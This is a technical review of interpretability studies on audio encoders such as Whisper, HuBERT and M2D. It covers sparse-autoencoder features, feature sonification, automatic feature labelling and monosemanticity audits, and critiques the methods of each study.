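Aparin and colleagues sorted the features of whole dictionaries by how often each is active in speech, music and other sounds. For each category, they measured the share of frames on which a feature is active and the share of recordings in which it is active at least once. They assigned a feature to the category with the highest share if it led the others by at least 4 percentage points for frames and 30 for recordings.

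The two measures can give different results for the same feature. Suppose a feature for cymbal crashes is active on 1% of music frames but in 60% of music recordings, and almost never in other audio. It counts as a music feature when measured by recordings but gets no category when measured by frames.

Music features made up roughly 20% to 28% of the features in Whisper small when counted by recordings, peaking near layer 5. By the same count, speech features peaked at about 13% in the middle layers and fell to a few percent by layer 7. But when counted by frames, speech features rose from about 2% to 3.5% between layers 6 and 7. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the later layers represent speech more locally. HuBERT had more speech features than Whisper when counted by recordings, but fewer when counted by frames. Features specific to other sounds were rare in Whisper and nearly absent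 in HuBERT.

These percentages depend heavily on the margins. The average feature is active on only 0.8% of frames, but it needs more than 4% in one category to have any chance of qualifying. If 50 features are active on the average speech frame, at most

50 / 0.04 = 1,250

features can be active on 4% of speech frames or more, which is 20% of the dictionary. A perfect "m" feature that is active on 3% of speech frames and never on anything else would not count as a speech feature. The low percentages by frames therefore don't mean that Whisper has few features for speech.

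Counting by recordings has a different problem. A longer recording gives a feature more chances to be active at least once. If a feature is active on a share p of frames, independently of one another, the chance that it appears somewhere in n frames is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, this is 22% for a five-second recording and 78% for a 30-second one. The 56-point gap would be enough to assign the feature to the category with longer recordings, even though the feature is equally common in both. Real activations come in clusters, which makes the effect smaller. Aparin and colleagues don't say whether they cut the recordings to the same length, which would remove the effect.

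The rule is hardest to meet for sound effects. Each of the 50 classes in ESC-50 has 2% of the recordings, so a feature that responded to every dog recording and nothing else would be active in only 2% of them, far short of the 30-point margin. A feature can qualify only by responding to many different sounds. Music recordings have much more in common with one another, such as steady pitches and a beat, so a single feature is more likely to respond to many of them.

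The researchers also compared the categories in pairs, which let a feature belong to more than one. For example, a feature for steady tones might be active on 2% of speech frames, 10% of frames with other sounds and 15% of music frames. It would count as a sound feature when other sounds are compared with speech, and as a music feature when all three are compared. Nearly all the sound features were also music features, and the percentages above leave out such overlaps. So the encoders may have many features that respond to sound effects, but few that respond to sound effects and not to music.

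### Laughing, whispering and sneezing

To find more specific features, Aparin and colleagues searched for ones that could identify a label by themselves. Their reference set had 1,000 recordings of ordinary speech, expressive speech and sound effects. For each feature, they tried a series of activation thresholds and calculated the F1 score for a label:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of recordings above the threshold that have the label, and R is the share of recordings with the label that are above the threshold. They kept features with a score above 0.5 at any threshold.

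| Label | HuBERT layers | Whisper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whispering | 1–5 | None reported |
| Laughter | 1–6 | 1, 6 and 9 |
| Sighs and sneezing | Within 1–7 | Within 1–7 |
| Animal sounds, breathing | No reliable feature | No reliable feature |

The best whispering feature, in HuBERT's fourth layer, scored 0.6. A detector would get the same score if it found 60% of the whispered recordings and 60% of the recordings it picked out were whispered. The early layers are a plausible place for such a feature, because the vocal folds don't vibrate during whispering, which changes the spectrum within a few hundredths of a second.

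A score above 0.5 is modest evidence when the search covers thousands of features and many thresholds, and Aparin and colleagues don't mention testing the highest-scoring features on a second set of recordings. The evidence is weaker still for rare labels, and they don't report how many recordings had each label. If the set contained only two sneezes, a feature active on both and on three unrelated recordings would score 0.57, even though most of its activations were wrong.

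Aparin and colleagues suggest that no single feature stood for animal sounds or breathing because the encoders spread this information over many features, but the choice of labels may be the reason instead. "Animal sounds" covers barks, birdsong and buzzing insects, which have little in common acoustically. Narrower features seem to exist, since Sadov found one for bird and insect calls, and an automatic captioning method labeled one of Aparin and colleagues' features "birds chirping". Breathing also occurs between sentences in speech, so even a perfect breathing feature would be active in many speech recordings that don't have the label, and the search would count each of these as an error.

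### Averaging spectrograms to find where speech starts

Another method finds features by averaging the sound around their activations. Aparin and colleagues took the recordings in which a feature was most active, cut out one second of spectrogram centered on each active frame, and averaged these windows. Averaging blurs details that differ between recordings, such as the words, and keeps what the recordings have in common. A feature for the start of speech should give an average with little energy before the center and a lot after it, and a feature for the end of speech should give the reverse.

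Both patterns appeared among the five features most specific to speech. In HuBERT's eleventh layer, feature 3249 marks the start of speech and feature 3081 marks the end. Similar features appeared in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper. Sadov's feature for the start of speech after silence came from a separately trained dictionary for another version of Whisper, which makes it less likely that such features are an artifact of one SAE.

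The researchers set out to find the beginnings and ends of words, but their method can find only boundaries where the energy changes. In continuous speech, most words run into the next without a pause. Sadov found a feature in Whisper tiny that was active between words even without silence. The method would miss such a feature because its average would have similar energy on both sides.

An average spectrogram also can't show whether a feature responds only to speech or to any sudden change in loudness. The two HuBERT features are much more active on speech than on music or other sounds, which suggests that a change in loudness isn't enough, but sounds with abrupt starts may be rarer in the non-speech recordings. Playing HuBERT a dog bark after a second of silence would test this for feature 3249.

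### Neurons in a general-purpose audio model

Whisper and HuBERT were trained mainly on speech, so they may not show how an encoder organizes sounds when speech is only one kind among many. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) studies M2D, a self-supervised, general-purpose audio encoder that learns by predicting hidden parts of its input. The paper compares M2D with a supervised network of the same design trained on AudioSet's labels. Each network has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, 36,864 in total.

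For every neuron, they measured the share of recordings P_c in each class c on which its activation was positive. They divided each share by the sum over all the classes, which gives numbers p_c that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active for only one class and highest if it is equally active for all classes. With three classes, equal shares of activity give 1.10, while shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.95. The researchers discarded the least active 5% of neurons and kept the 1% with the lowest entropy (2% for the two collections of sound events). They then counted a neuron for a class if its activity for that class was in the top 5%.

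| Classes | Neurons per class, self-supervised | Neurons per class, supervised | Classes covered, self-supervised | Classes covered, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound events (ESC-50) | 37.9 | 24.7 | 98% | 94% |
| Sound events (GISE-51) | 42.3 | 23.4 | 100% | 80% |
| Music genres | 70.2 | 48.1 | 100% | 75% |
| Emotions | 172.0 | 98.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Languages | 199.2 | 106.7 | 100% | 100% |
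| Speakers by gender and nationality | 28.7 | 8.4 | 100% | 49% |

Kawamura and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training produces neurons for nearly every class, while training on fixed labels leaves some classes without them. The coverage figures support this, especially for gender and nationality, which AudioSet's labels mostly don't cover.

The "class-specific neurons" are less specific than their name suggests. Keeping the lowest 1% always leaves about 350 neurons, however selective they are. With 199.2 neurons for each of six languages, the average neuron must count for more than three languages. The self-supervised network has more neurons per class, but this is therefore not clearly an advantage. Both networks start with a pool of the same size, so the supervised network's neurons may each count for fewer classes, which would make them more specific.

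The most informative results come from measuring how much the neurons for different classes overlap, using IoU, the same measure Aparin and colleagues used to match features. In the self-supervised network, the neurons for women's voices in one dataset overlapped mainly with those for women's voices in another, and likewise for men's. The supervised network had almost no such overlap. In both networks, some neurons for musical pitch recurred across two kinds of synthesizer, mostly those for the lowest and highest octaves.

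Neurons for sound events overlapped less between datasets, even when both datasets had the same class. The neurons for laughter and flushing toilets matched fairly well. But the neurons for coughing overlapped more with the other dataset's neurons for dogs than with its neurons for coughing, and those for trains overlapped more with those for wind, perhaps because recordings of trains often contain wind. Like Sadov's features for sirens and crying babies, these neurons seem to respond more to the sound itself than to its source.

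Other groupings fit this pattern. Classical music shared neurons with jazz, and angry speech with happy speech, which is also energetic. German shared neurons with English, while Spanish, French, Italian and Russian formed a second group. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that German and English grouped separately because they weaken unstressed vowels. Russian also weakens them, so it should have joined German and English if that were the main reason. Differences in how volunteers recorded each language could also have affected the groups.

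The researchers tested whether the neurons matter by setting some of them to zero. Removing the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness reduced accuracy on those two emotions and had little effect on the others, while removing 22 random neurons caused smaller, scattered changes. This fits the idea that the neurons help identify energetic speech. The music result is harder to interpret. Removing the 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz improved recognition of country and pop, while removing random neurons changed nothing. The neurons clearly affect the classifier, but the improvement is not evidence that it needs them to recognize classical music or jazz.

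### The effect of the training mix

The recordings used to train an SAE also influence which features it finds. Training minimizes the total error over all frames, so a feature for a common sound reduces the loss more than an equally good feature for a rare one. Aparin and colleagues took about 45% of their training frames, or 225 million, from a music collection of 3,777 hours. They took only 75 million from all other non-speech sounds, even though they gave collections of sound effects high weights.

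The many music features in Whisper may therefore partly reflect the SAE's training data. That data can't explain the differences between Whisper and HuBERT, however, because the researchers trained both SAEs on the same mix. Those differences must come from the encoders or from how well each SAE trained.

Sadov trained two dictionaries, both from block 16 of a large Whisper model. The one trained on speech contained features for "s" and "t/d", while the one trained on AudioSet contained features for sirens and keyboards. The training data may explain much of this difference, but so may the recordings he used to search for features. He searched the first dictionary with speech and the second with sound effects, and a search can return only the kinds of sound in its recordings. Searching both dictionaries with both collections would show how much of the difference is in the features themselves.

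The encoder's training matters as well, since an SAE can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. Qiu and colleagues trained Whisper large-v3 further on 20 million recordings (80% speech, 10% music and 10% other sounds), each with a transcript or a written description. Their probe's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 77.5% on ESC-50 and from 81.0% to 86.0% on music genres, with no loss in recognizing spoken commands. Comparing otherwise identical SAEs trained on the original and updated encoders would show whether the extra information appears as new features for particular sounds or as small changes in many existing ones.

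## Turning features into sound

People can often tell what a feature in an image network responds to by looking at the image patches that activate it most. Audio is harder to inspect. Few people can look at a spectrogram and read the words or tell a cough from a sneeze. Listening to a single frame doesn't help much either. A frame lasts 20 milliseconds, and in a voice with a pitch of 100 Hz the vocal folds vibrate only twice in that time, so the frame sounds like a click. A longer clip is easier to recognize, but then the listener has to guess which of its sounds activated the feature.

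Researchers have turned features into sound by playing real recordings, optimizing artificial sounds, and training other networks to convert activations into audio. Methods that generate more of the sound can isolate a feature more freely, but they make it harder to know whether what the listener hears comes from the feature or the method.

### Amplified clips and the choice of recordings

Reid's method changes the recordings least, since she only turned up the volume around the frame where the activation peaked. She used it for neurons and for sparse features from small SAEs she trained on the last two blocks of Whisper tiny. She heard "r", "n", "p", "l" and "an/in/on" in the top clips of individual features.

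These clips can contain only sounds from the dataset, and which clips are found also depends on how a program searches it. In a study of Jasper, a convolutional speech recognizer, researchers collected the 20 half-second clips that activated each feature most and counted the words and phonemes in them. Features in shallow layers responded to phonemes, and those in deep layers responded to longer words. For many shallow features, more than 90% of the clips came from speakers of one gender. This was less common in deep layers, and the researchers concluded that shallow layers preserve the speaker's pitch while deep ones discard it.

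The shallow result is unlikely to be chance. More than 90% of 20 clips means at least 19, and even if men spoke 70% of the recordings, random selection would give 19 or 20 clips of men for only about 0.8% of features. The deep result is weaker evidence, because a feature for "water" could have top clips from both men and women and still be slightly more active for women on average. A probe could then detect gender by combining many such features.

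The Jasper researchers also ranked words by a feature's average activation across speakers. With this search, a feature that prefers "o" in a low voice looks like a feature for "o". The original search would return men saying "o", and a listener might think the feature was for men's voices.

### Optimizing a sound for one unit

A program can optimize a sound to activate a unit, and the result doesn't have to resemble anything in a dataset. The program starts with faint noise, calculates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the unit, and changes the input in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats these steps while keeping the network's weights fixed.

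Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, did this for an 11-layer network that outputs letters. For each phoneme, they chose the five neurons that responded most and optimized a spectrogram x to minimize

loss = −Σ₊ zₙ + Σ₋ zₙ + (15/r) L₁(x) + (0.1/r) L₂(x)

Here zₙ is a neuron's value before its activation function. The first sum covers neurons that the phoneme makes more active, and the second covers those that it makes less active. L₁ and L₂ penalize large input values, so the program adds less energy that isn't needed to change the neurons' values. Dividing by r, the length of input that the neurons can respond to, keeps the penalties from becoming stronger in deeper layers.

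After 16 steps, the input for second-layer neurons that respond to the vowel in "cat" had energy near 700 and 1,900 Hz, where that vowel's resonances lie. The input for "t" had several sudden drops in energy. Inputs for deeper layers looked so unnatural that Krug and Stober left them out. They warned that stronger regularization might make such inputs look more natural but could also lead to misleading interpretations.

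For Whisper's neurons, it would be important to optimize the value before the activation function, as Krug and Stober did. GELU's output is lowest at an input of around −0.75, so a program raising the output of a neuron whose input starts at −2 will push the input down towards −3, away from the sound that would activate the neuron. A sparse feature's activation is usually exactly zero and stays at zero after a small change to the sound, so the program would need to optimize the feature's value before selection.

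*Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) describes optimizing waveforms to activate single units in wav2vec 2.0. The program generates random strengths for all frequencies, divides each by its frequency, and converts the result to a waveform. During optimization, it shifts the sound slightly and adds noise so the result can't depend on exact sample values. It rewards activation at one moment and encourages silence elsewhere.

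The results for early transformer layers sounded "faintly speech-like". Part of the resemblance may come from the method, because dividing by frequency favors low frequencies, where speech also has most of its energy. Running the same program on a network with random weights would show how speech-like the results sound without training.

### Matching a whole layer

Instead of exciting one unit, a program can look for a sound x that gives a layer the same activations as a real recording x₀:

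minimize ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖²

where h is the list of all the layer's activations. Whatever differs between the two sounds is something the layer ignores, or at least something the optimization could change without affecting the layer much.

In *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion* (2017), Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues applied this to a recognizer with ten convolution layers followed by fully connected ones. They first optimized a spectrogram, then converted it to a waveform and optimized that directly. Reconstructions from the first layer were nearly exact. Listeners could still recognize the speaker's gender in reconstructions from the tenth. Those from the next two layers were highly distorted, with barely intelligible words and no recognizable speaker.

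For those two layers, the researchers had to add a penalty for differences in loudness. The recognizer predicted "no letter" for both silence and white noise, so its deep activations may not have given the program enough information to make a pause silent without the penalty.

Chorowski and colleagues also tested how well they could identify speakers from correlations between the activations in each layer. Accuracy was close to 95% in the first few layers and fell in deeper ones. The decline was smaller in a network with random weights, so training must cause much of the loss of speaker information.

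In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used the same approach to compare networks with people. A model metamer is a sound that produces almost the same activations in a network as a natural recording, although the two may sound quite different to a person. They started from white noise and kept a result only if the network recognized the same word in it as in the recording, and if the two sounds' activations matched far more closely than those of two randomly chosen recordings.

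In the study, two trained networks and 20 people had to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from the same 793 words. People recognized far fewer metamers from late layers than from early ones, and the late ones sounded like noise, though the networks still recognized the words. Training the networks on sounds with small changes designed to fool them made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but many from late layers remained unrecognizable.

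These results make an optimized sound difficult to interpret. It may sound like noise even when the optimization worked perfectly, and if regularization makes it sound like speech, it may just be the most natural of many sounds that the network responds to similarly. The problem is probably worse for a single feature than for a layer, because many more sounds can raise a feature's single value than can match the thousands of values in a layer.

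In an image network, Feather and colleagues found that a smoothness penalty made metamers more recognizable, but still far less recognizable than natural images. So a simple penalty that favors natural-looking inputs does not remove the mismatch between the network and human perception.

### Training a synthesizer

A trained synthesizer avoids a separate search for each sound. Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What does a network layer hear?*, trained one for each layer they studied in two kinds of speech recognizer. Each synthesizer was a small network trained to reproduce one frame's column of the spectrogram from that frame's activations. They withheld neighboring frames so that it could not guess missing sounds from context.

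A separate program then judged whether two synthesized recordings had the same speaker. The table gives its equal error rate, which is its error rate when set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject pairs equally often. The rate was 3.34% on the original recordings, and guessing gives 50%. The recognizer has convolution layers followed by recurrent layers. The researchers trained one copy with added noise and one without.

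| Layer | Clean speech, trained with noise | Equally loud noise, trained with noise | Equally loud noise, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4.38% | 23.15% | 23.18% |
| Fourth convolution | 7.18% | 28.62% | 29.80% |
| First recurrent | 16.48% | 31.50% | 37.66% |
| Third recurrent | 30.03% | 34.91% | 44.56% |
| Fifth recurrent | 48.07% | 46.22% | 48.13% |

By the last layer, the program could hardly tell speakers apart. Human listeners also found it much harder to match voices in the deeper layers, although they heard only ten sets of recordings per layer. In one example, background piano music was mostly gone from the first recurrent layer of the copy trained with noise, but still present in the other copy.

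The loss of speaker information fits the Jasper results, but a synthesizer that reads one frame at a time could miss information spread over several frames. Its output can also make a layer seem to contain information it lacks. Li and colleagues trained their synthesizers to minimize the absolute error. Suppose a layer records which vowel the speaker is saying but not who is speaking, and the energy in one frequency band is 1, 2 or 6 for three equally common voices. The synthesizer's average error is smallest if it always outputs 2, the middle value, so every speaker comes out with the same plausible voice.

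The same problem affects a synthesizer for Whisper. *Speaking Clearly* trained a vocoder, a network that generates waveforms, on the frozen outputs of Whisper's last encoder layer. The voices in the output had a similarity of 0.81 to the originals, where 1 is identical. But the training recordings, from the LJSpeech collection, all have the same reader, so the vocoder could have learned her voice from them even if Whisper's vectors contained nothing about it.

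The sound quality was poor, scoring 1.24 on a measure where the original recording scores 4.55. After the researchers removed the positional encodings and the GELUs in Whisper's two convolution layers, speech from the same kind of vocoder scored 3.67. The vocoder can therefore produce good speech from suitable vectors, so the unmodified encoder's output must lack acoustic detail or hold it in a form the vocoder can't use. Separate linear probes on Mandarin speech support this. The correlation between predicted and actual pitch fell from 0.78 to 0.58 in the later layers of standard Whisper but stayed near 0.76 in the simplified version. The later layers of standard Whisper still hold some pitch information, since the correlation there is well above zero.

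A more powerful generator can fill in more missing information. In *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) adapted a text-to-music generator and trained it to rebuild five-second music clips from the vectors of several encoders. For each reconstruction, they checked whether the most similar of 26,367 clips was the original. They also compared the ten tags that a music tagger rated most likely for each reconstruction with those for its original.

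| Encoder | Original ranked first | Shared tags |
|---|---|---|
| VGGish (sound classifier) | 0.4% | 73% |
| CLAP (matches audio to text), one vector per clip | 0.6% | 75% |
| ConvNeXt (sound classifier), all frequency positions | 35.2% | 81% |
| EnCodec (audio codec) | 89.4% | 85% |

With VGGish, the reconstruction shares most of its tags with the original clip but can almost never be used to identify it. A listener might hear the same instruments playing different notes. The identification score of 0.4% is still about 100 times better than chance, so the vectors contain some information about the particular clip. The tag scores are harder to judge because Glytsos and McFee give no figure for unrelated clips, which might also share many tags.

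### Playing edited codec features

With an audio codec, researchers can edit a sparse feature and play the result through the codec's own decoder, without training a synthesizer. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on EnCodec and two other audio models, then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and brightness of tone from the sparse features. Pitch was the easiest to predict, with 75% to 87% accuracy over 66 categories.

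To change the pitch, they added the probe's weights for the target note to the feature activations and decoded the result. In their one example, a choral recording, stronger edits made the chosen note more prominent while loudness and brightness stayed mostly the same. Each edit changed many features at once, so the result is better evidence about the probe's direction than about any one feature. The SAE was also not very sparse. About 95% of its 16,384 features were inactive at a time, which leaves around 800 active, while EnCodec's vectors have only 128 coordinates.

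Before editing any sound, Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs preserve accent information. They compared classifiers trained on sparse features with ones trained on the codec's original vectors, for four codecs and 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. For American versus British accents, accuracy fell least for the codec DAC in 13 of the 16 combinations.

The researchers also gave classifiers only part of the sparse representation. One version recorded only which features were active. The other listed the activation strengths from highest to lowest, without identifying the features. For DAC and EnCodec, the strengths were generally more useful. In one DAC setting, the F1 score fell by 4.78 points with the strengths alone and by 9.88 points with only the identities of the active features.

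This is odd if particular features stand for particular accents, because the list of strengths doesn't show which features they belong to. The strengths may reflect something broader, such as recording quality. The recordings came from 11 datasets, and if American and British speakers were mostly in different ones, a classifier could have partly learned to tell the datasets apart. For the other two codecs, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, the identities of the active features were more useful, which makes a feature-by-feature explanation more plausible.

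In their steering study, Wang and colleagues edited features linked to age, gender and accent in five codecs. They calculated how many frames per recording each feature is active on for two groups of speakers, r₁ and r₂, and scored it with

s = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂ + 100τ)

where τ is the median of r₁ + r₂ over all features that are ever active. They took the 30 features with the highest scores and the 30 with the lowest. On each frame where one of these was active, they set it to +α if it belonged to the target group and −α if it belonged to the original group. Then they decoded the sound and had classifiers estimate the speaker's traits.

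| Edit | Effect on the classifier's estimate |
|---|---|
| Female to male | Strong in all five codecs |
| Male to female | Strong in three, weaker in DAC and EnCodec |
| Over 60 to under 30 | Younger in all five |
| Under 30 to over 60 | Inconsistent; highest average was 52 years, in SpeechTokenizer |
| American to British, and the reverse | Usually in the intended direction, but stronger edits didn't always help |
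| American to South Asian | Modest |
| South Asian to American | More consistent |

In every codec, even setting all 60 features to zero (α = 0) made the gender classifier much less likely to label women's speech as female. Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 2,000 features to erase such information, but they retrained their classifier after each deletion, while Wang and colleagues used a fixed one.

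As a control, Wang and colleagues edited randomly chosen features in Mimi, which had less effect on every trait and hardly any on gender. This suggests that their selection method works, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the method favors frequently active features, and editing these changes more of the sound. Because of the large constant in the formula, a typical feature that is active only for women scores about 0.01, while one that is ten times as active but favors women only 60 to 40 scores 0.018. Mimi's SAE has 5,120 features with 52 active per frame, so 60 random ones would include only 0.6 active features per frame on average. Random features about as active as the selected ones would make a better control.

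The edits also had side effects. A speech recognizer generally made more errors on the edited speech, and a program that predicts listeners' ratings of sound quality gave it lower scores. Larger changes in the intended trait often came with more damage. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected features don't fully separate the speaker's traits from the rest of the speech.

### Testing a sound for one of Whisper's features

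Researchers have so far worked from real recordings to study Whisper's sparse features. Reid and Sadov listened to the clips that activated each feature most strongly. Aparin and colleagues averaged spectrograms and joined a feature's active frames into two-second clips for a captioning program. Nobody appears to have published sounds optimized to activate these features, or to have turned edited features into audio.

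Whisper's decoder produces text, so turning an edited feature into sound would require a vocoder like the one in *Speaking Clearly*, trained on many voices. The program would edit the feature, rebuild the layer's vectors with the SAE, and pass them to the vocoder. Choi and colleagues did something similar with articulatory directions in WavLM. The usual controls, the unedited SAE reconstruction and equally large edits to other features, would help to separate the effects of the edit from those of the vocoder.

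A faithful sound, played back to Whisper, should activate the feature at the intended frame and more strongly than the unedited version does. This test would detect a vocoder that ignored the edit or replaced it with something more natural. But the test isn't enough to show that a sound is faithful, because a burst of noise could pass it, just as a metamer does.

The sound should also help people predict what the feature does on real recordings. To test this, listeners could hear only the generated sound, then choose which of two new recordings activates the feature more. The pairs should include moderate activations and sounds from outside the SAE's training data. A second group should make the same choices after hearing a sound generated for a different feature. If both groups did equally well, the original sound would have given listeners no information specific to its feature, even if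 they clearly heard an "m" in it.

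## Labelling features and testing whether each has one meaning

Reid could label fifty neurons by ear, but the SAEs that Aparin and colleagues trained on the 12 encoder layers of Whisper small have 73,728 features in total. At a minute per feature, a listener would need more than 1,200 hours to label them all, so researchers have built programs that write the labels.

### Labels written from captions

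*AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) labels neurons in networks that classify sounds. A captioning model first describes every recording in the ESC-50 dataset. For each neuron, a language model then lists what the descriptions of the most activating recordings have in common, and does the same for the least activating ones. AND deletes from the first list any point that closely resembles one in the second. If both groups of recordings are "clear", for example, clarity doesn't explain the neuron's activity.

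A simpler version picks a label from a fixed list. It scores how closely each recording's description matches each label, then chooses the label whose scores best follow the neuron's activations.

The researchers tested this version on output neurons because training assigns each one to one of the 50 classes, so its correct label is known. They used AST and two copies of BEATs, a self-supervised audio encoder.

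| Network | Sounds classified correctly | Output neurons labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.0% | 100% |
| BEATs, all layers trained on ESC-50 | 89.75% | 76% |
| BEATs, only the output layer trained on ESC-50 | 84.75% | 58% |

In the last network, the method mislabeled 21 of 50 neurons that each had one intended meaning. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to the network's mistakes, since a neuron for dogs that is also active on some cats looks less like one for dogs.

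Neurons in the middle layers have no predefined meaning. The researchers took 120 of these neurons in AST and rated how well each one's written description fitted the five recordings that activated it most. The average rating was 3.49 out of 5. They did the rating themselves because crowd workers had struggled to describe what the recordings shared.

They also removed the neurons whose descriptions mentioned a given class, about 2,800 at a time. In AST, this lowered the network's confidence by 10.73 on recordings of that class and by 6.83 on the others. Removing 3,000 random neurons lowered confidence more, but by nearly the same amount for both groups (13.52 and 13.48). The descriptions therefore contain some information about what the neurons do. Labels from the fixed list didn't pass this test, because removing neurons chosen by those labels lowered confidence slightly more on the other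 classes than on the chosen one.

### A "ba" feature labeled as a man speaking

Aparin and colleagues used captions to label sparse features. For each feature, they took the recordings that activated it most, joined the frames where its activation exceeded 0.1, and cut the result into two-second segments. A captioning model described each segment, and the language model GPT-4o mini combined the descriptions into one label. Some of the labels, such as "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing", were missing from the datasets' own annotations.

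The method worked badly for speech sounds. One feature was active on the syllable "ba", but the program labeled it "a man is speaking". Features for single vowels had a similar problem, because the captioning model can describe a series of people all saying "a" as a conversation.

Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and sound effects. Joining the frames probably makes the problem worse. If each "ba" lasts ten frames, a two-second segment contains ten of them in a row, without the words they came from, and few captioned recordings sound like that.

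Speech was the most common kind of label for both Whisper and HuBERT. Some of these labels may be wrong too, since most of the test recordings contained speech and the threshold of 0.1 is low. A feature that responds strongly to a rare sound and weakly to ordinary speech could be labelled as a speech feature.

### Measuring how well a label fits

Precision and recall, the two parts of the F1 score, measure how well a label fits a feature. Counted over frames, precision is the share of active frames that fit the label, and recall is the share of fitting frames that are active. If a man is speaking whenever the "ba" feature is active, the label "a man is speaking" has perfect precision but low recall, because men say many other things.

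Suppose 400 of 1,000 frames contain speech and 10 contain "ba". A feature is active on eight of the "ba" frames and two "da" frames.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Speech | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/400 = 0.025 | 0.05 |

Checking a label only against the top-activating clips tests its precision and favours broader labels. The ratings in *AND* have this weakness because the raters heard only recordings that activated the neuron.

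*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* describes a better procedure for labelling features in speech synthesizers. A language model that accepts audio receives five recordings that activate a feature and five that don't, and labels the feature with the property that best separates them. All the recordings contain speech, so "speech" can't be the label. The researchers then test whether the activating recordings have something in common, whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new audio, and whether repeating the procedure gives a similar label. In the synthesizer Qwen3-TTS, 684 features passed, including one for whispered or very breathy speech.

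Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, tried to measure directly whether a feature has one meaning. They studied the language-model layers of Qwen2-Audio and gave each feature the score

m = (E_H − E_L) / σ

E_H is the average similarity between the four recordings that represent the feature best, E_L is the same average for the four that represent it worst, and σ measures how much the similarities vary. The similarities come from CLAP, a model trained to match audio with written descriptions. Labels for the highest-scoring features matched the annotations of a sound-effects collection with an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the program wrote labels from random recordings.

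This score would probably miss a phoneme feature. Descriptions of audio rarely mention phonemes, so CLAP may treat any four clips of men talking as similar, whether or not they share a "ba". Faisal and colleagues' method of choosing recordings also favors long sounds, because it multiplies a feature's average activation by the share of positions on which it is active. A "ba" with strength 10 on 5 of 500 positions gets 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A faint hum with strength 0.2 throughout the recording gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, 200 times as much.

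### How many features a label needs

A feature can have one meaning without covering everything its label refers to. If one feature is active on "ba" in low voices and another on "ba" in high voices, both can have perfect precision for "ba", but each is active on only some of the "ba" syllables. Researchers therefore also count how many features they need to predict a label.

Completeness turns this count into a score between 0 and 1. A regression predicts some property, such as pitch, from all the features, and p_i is feature i's share of the total weight. In the usual definition, with D features,

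C = 1 + Σ p_i log_D p_i

With four features, completeness is 1 if one of them has all the weight, 0.5 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four do.

*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* applied this measure to the SAEs for AST, HuBERT, WavLM and MERT. The researchers measured 88 properties of 400 singing recordings, including pitch, loudness and the resonances of the voice, and predicted each one from the sparse features and, separately, from the original activations. The sparse features predicted the properties about as well as the original activations, except when very few features were active. Their completeness was also higher, and it rose further as fewer features were active.

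Part of the rise in completeness may come from the formula, which gives a higher score when the same number of features is drawn from a larger set. If pitch depends equally on 50 of the original vector's 768 coordinates, completeness is 0.41, but if it depends equally on 50 of a dictionary's 2,048 sparse features, completeness is 0.49. This can't explain why completeness kept rising within dictionaries of the same size, so the information probably did become more concentrated.

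Each reported average covers only the ten properties that scored highest on that measure. The ten best-predicted properties may not be the ten with the highest completeness, so the averages don't show that any particular property kept its information and also became more concentrated. Properties with higher entropy, whose values are harder to guess in advance, had lower completeness.

High completeness also doesn't mean that each feature has one meaning. If a single feature predicted both pitch and loudness, completeness would be 1 for both. The framework the researchers followed includes a separate measure of how many properties each feature predicts, but they didn't report it.

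### An audit of seven encoders

A 2026 audit by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, looked for features with one meaning in seven audio encoders, including Whisper small. Besides SAEs, it used transcoders. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input x, it uses the feature activations f(x) to predict y, the activations at a later point in the network:

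ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

In the audit, x comes from one layer and y is the representation in the next. The features could explain how the encoder gets from one layer to the next if they are understandable and the prediction is accurate. Cho, Kang and colleagues report in *FTC* that polysemantic features remain a problem for both SAEs and transcoders in vision-language models.

The audit's transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the next layer's variance, but Batra and colleagues found no "class-monosemantic routing" in Whisper small. The audit's abstract doesn't define this term, but it presumably means that none of the transcoder features they counted as carrying information between layers was specific to one class.

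The transcoders' prediction accuracy was only weakly correlated with how monosemantic their features were. The correlation was 0.123 across the layer transitions studied, so accuracy accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance in monosemanticity. If nearly all the transcoders were very accurate, however, accuracy may have varied too little to reveal a stronger relationship.

The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because each transformer block only adds to the residual stream. If the additions make up 2% of the variance in the next layer and are unrelated to what was already there, a transcoder that copies its input explains the other 98%. Measuring how much of the additions the transcoder explains would be a harder test.

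Batra and colleagues also counted the SAE features that carry the evidence for a label. In CLAP the average was only about eight, while in the speech encoders the evidence was spread over larger sets of more polysemantic features. This fits the earlier finding that removing gender or accent from the encoders' activations takes about 2,000 features.

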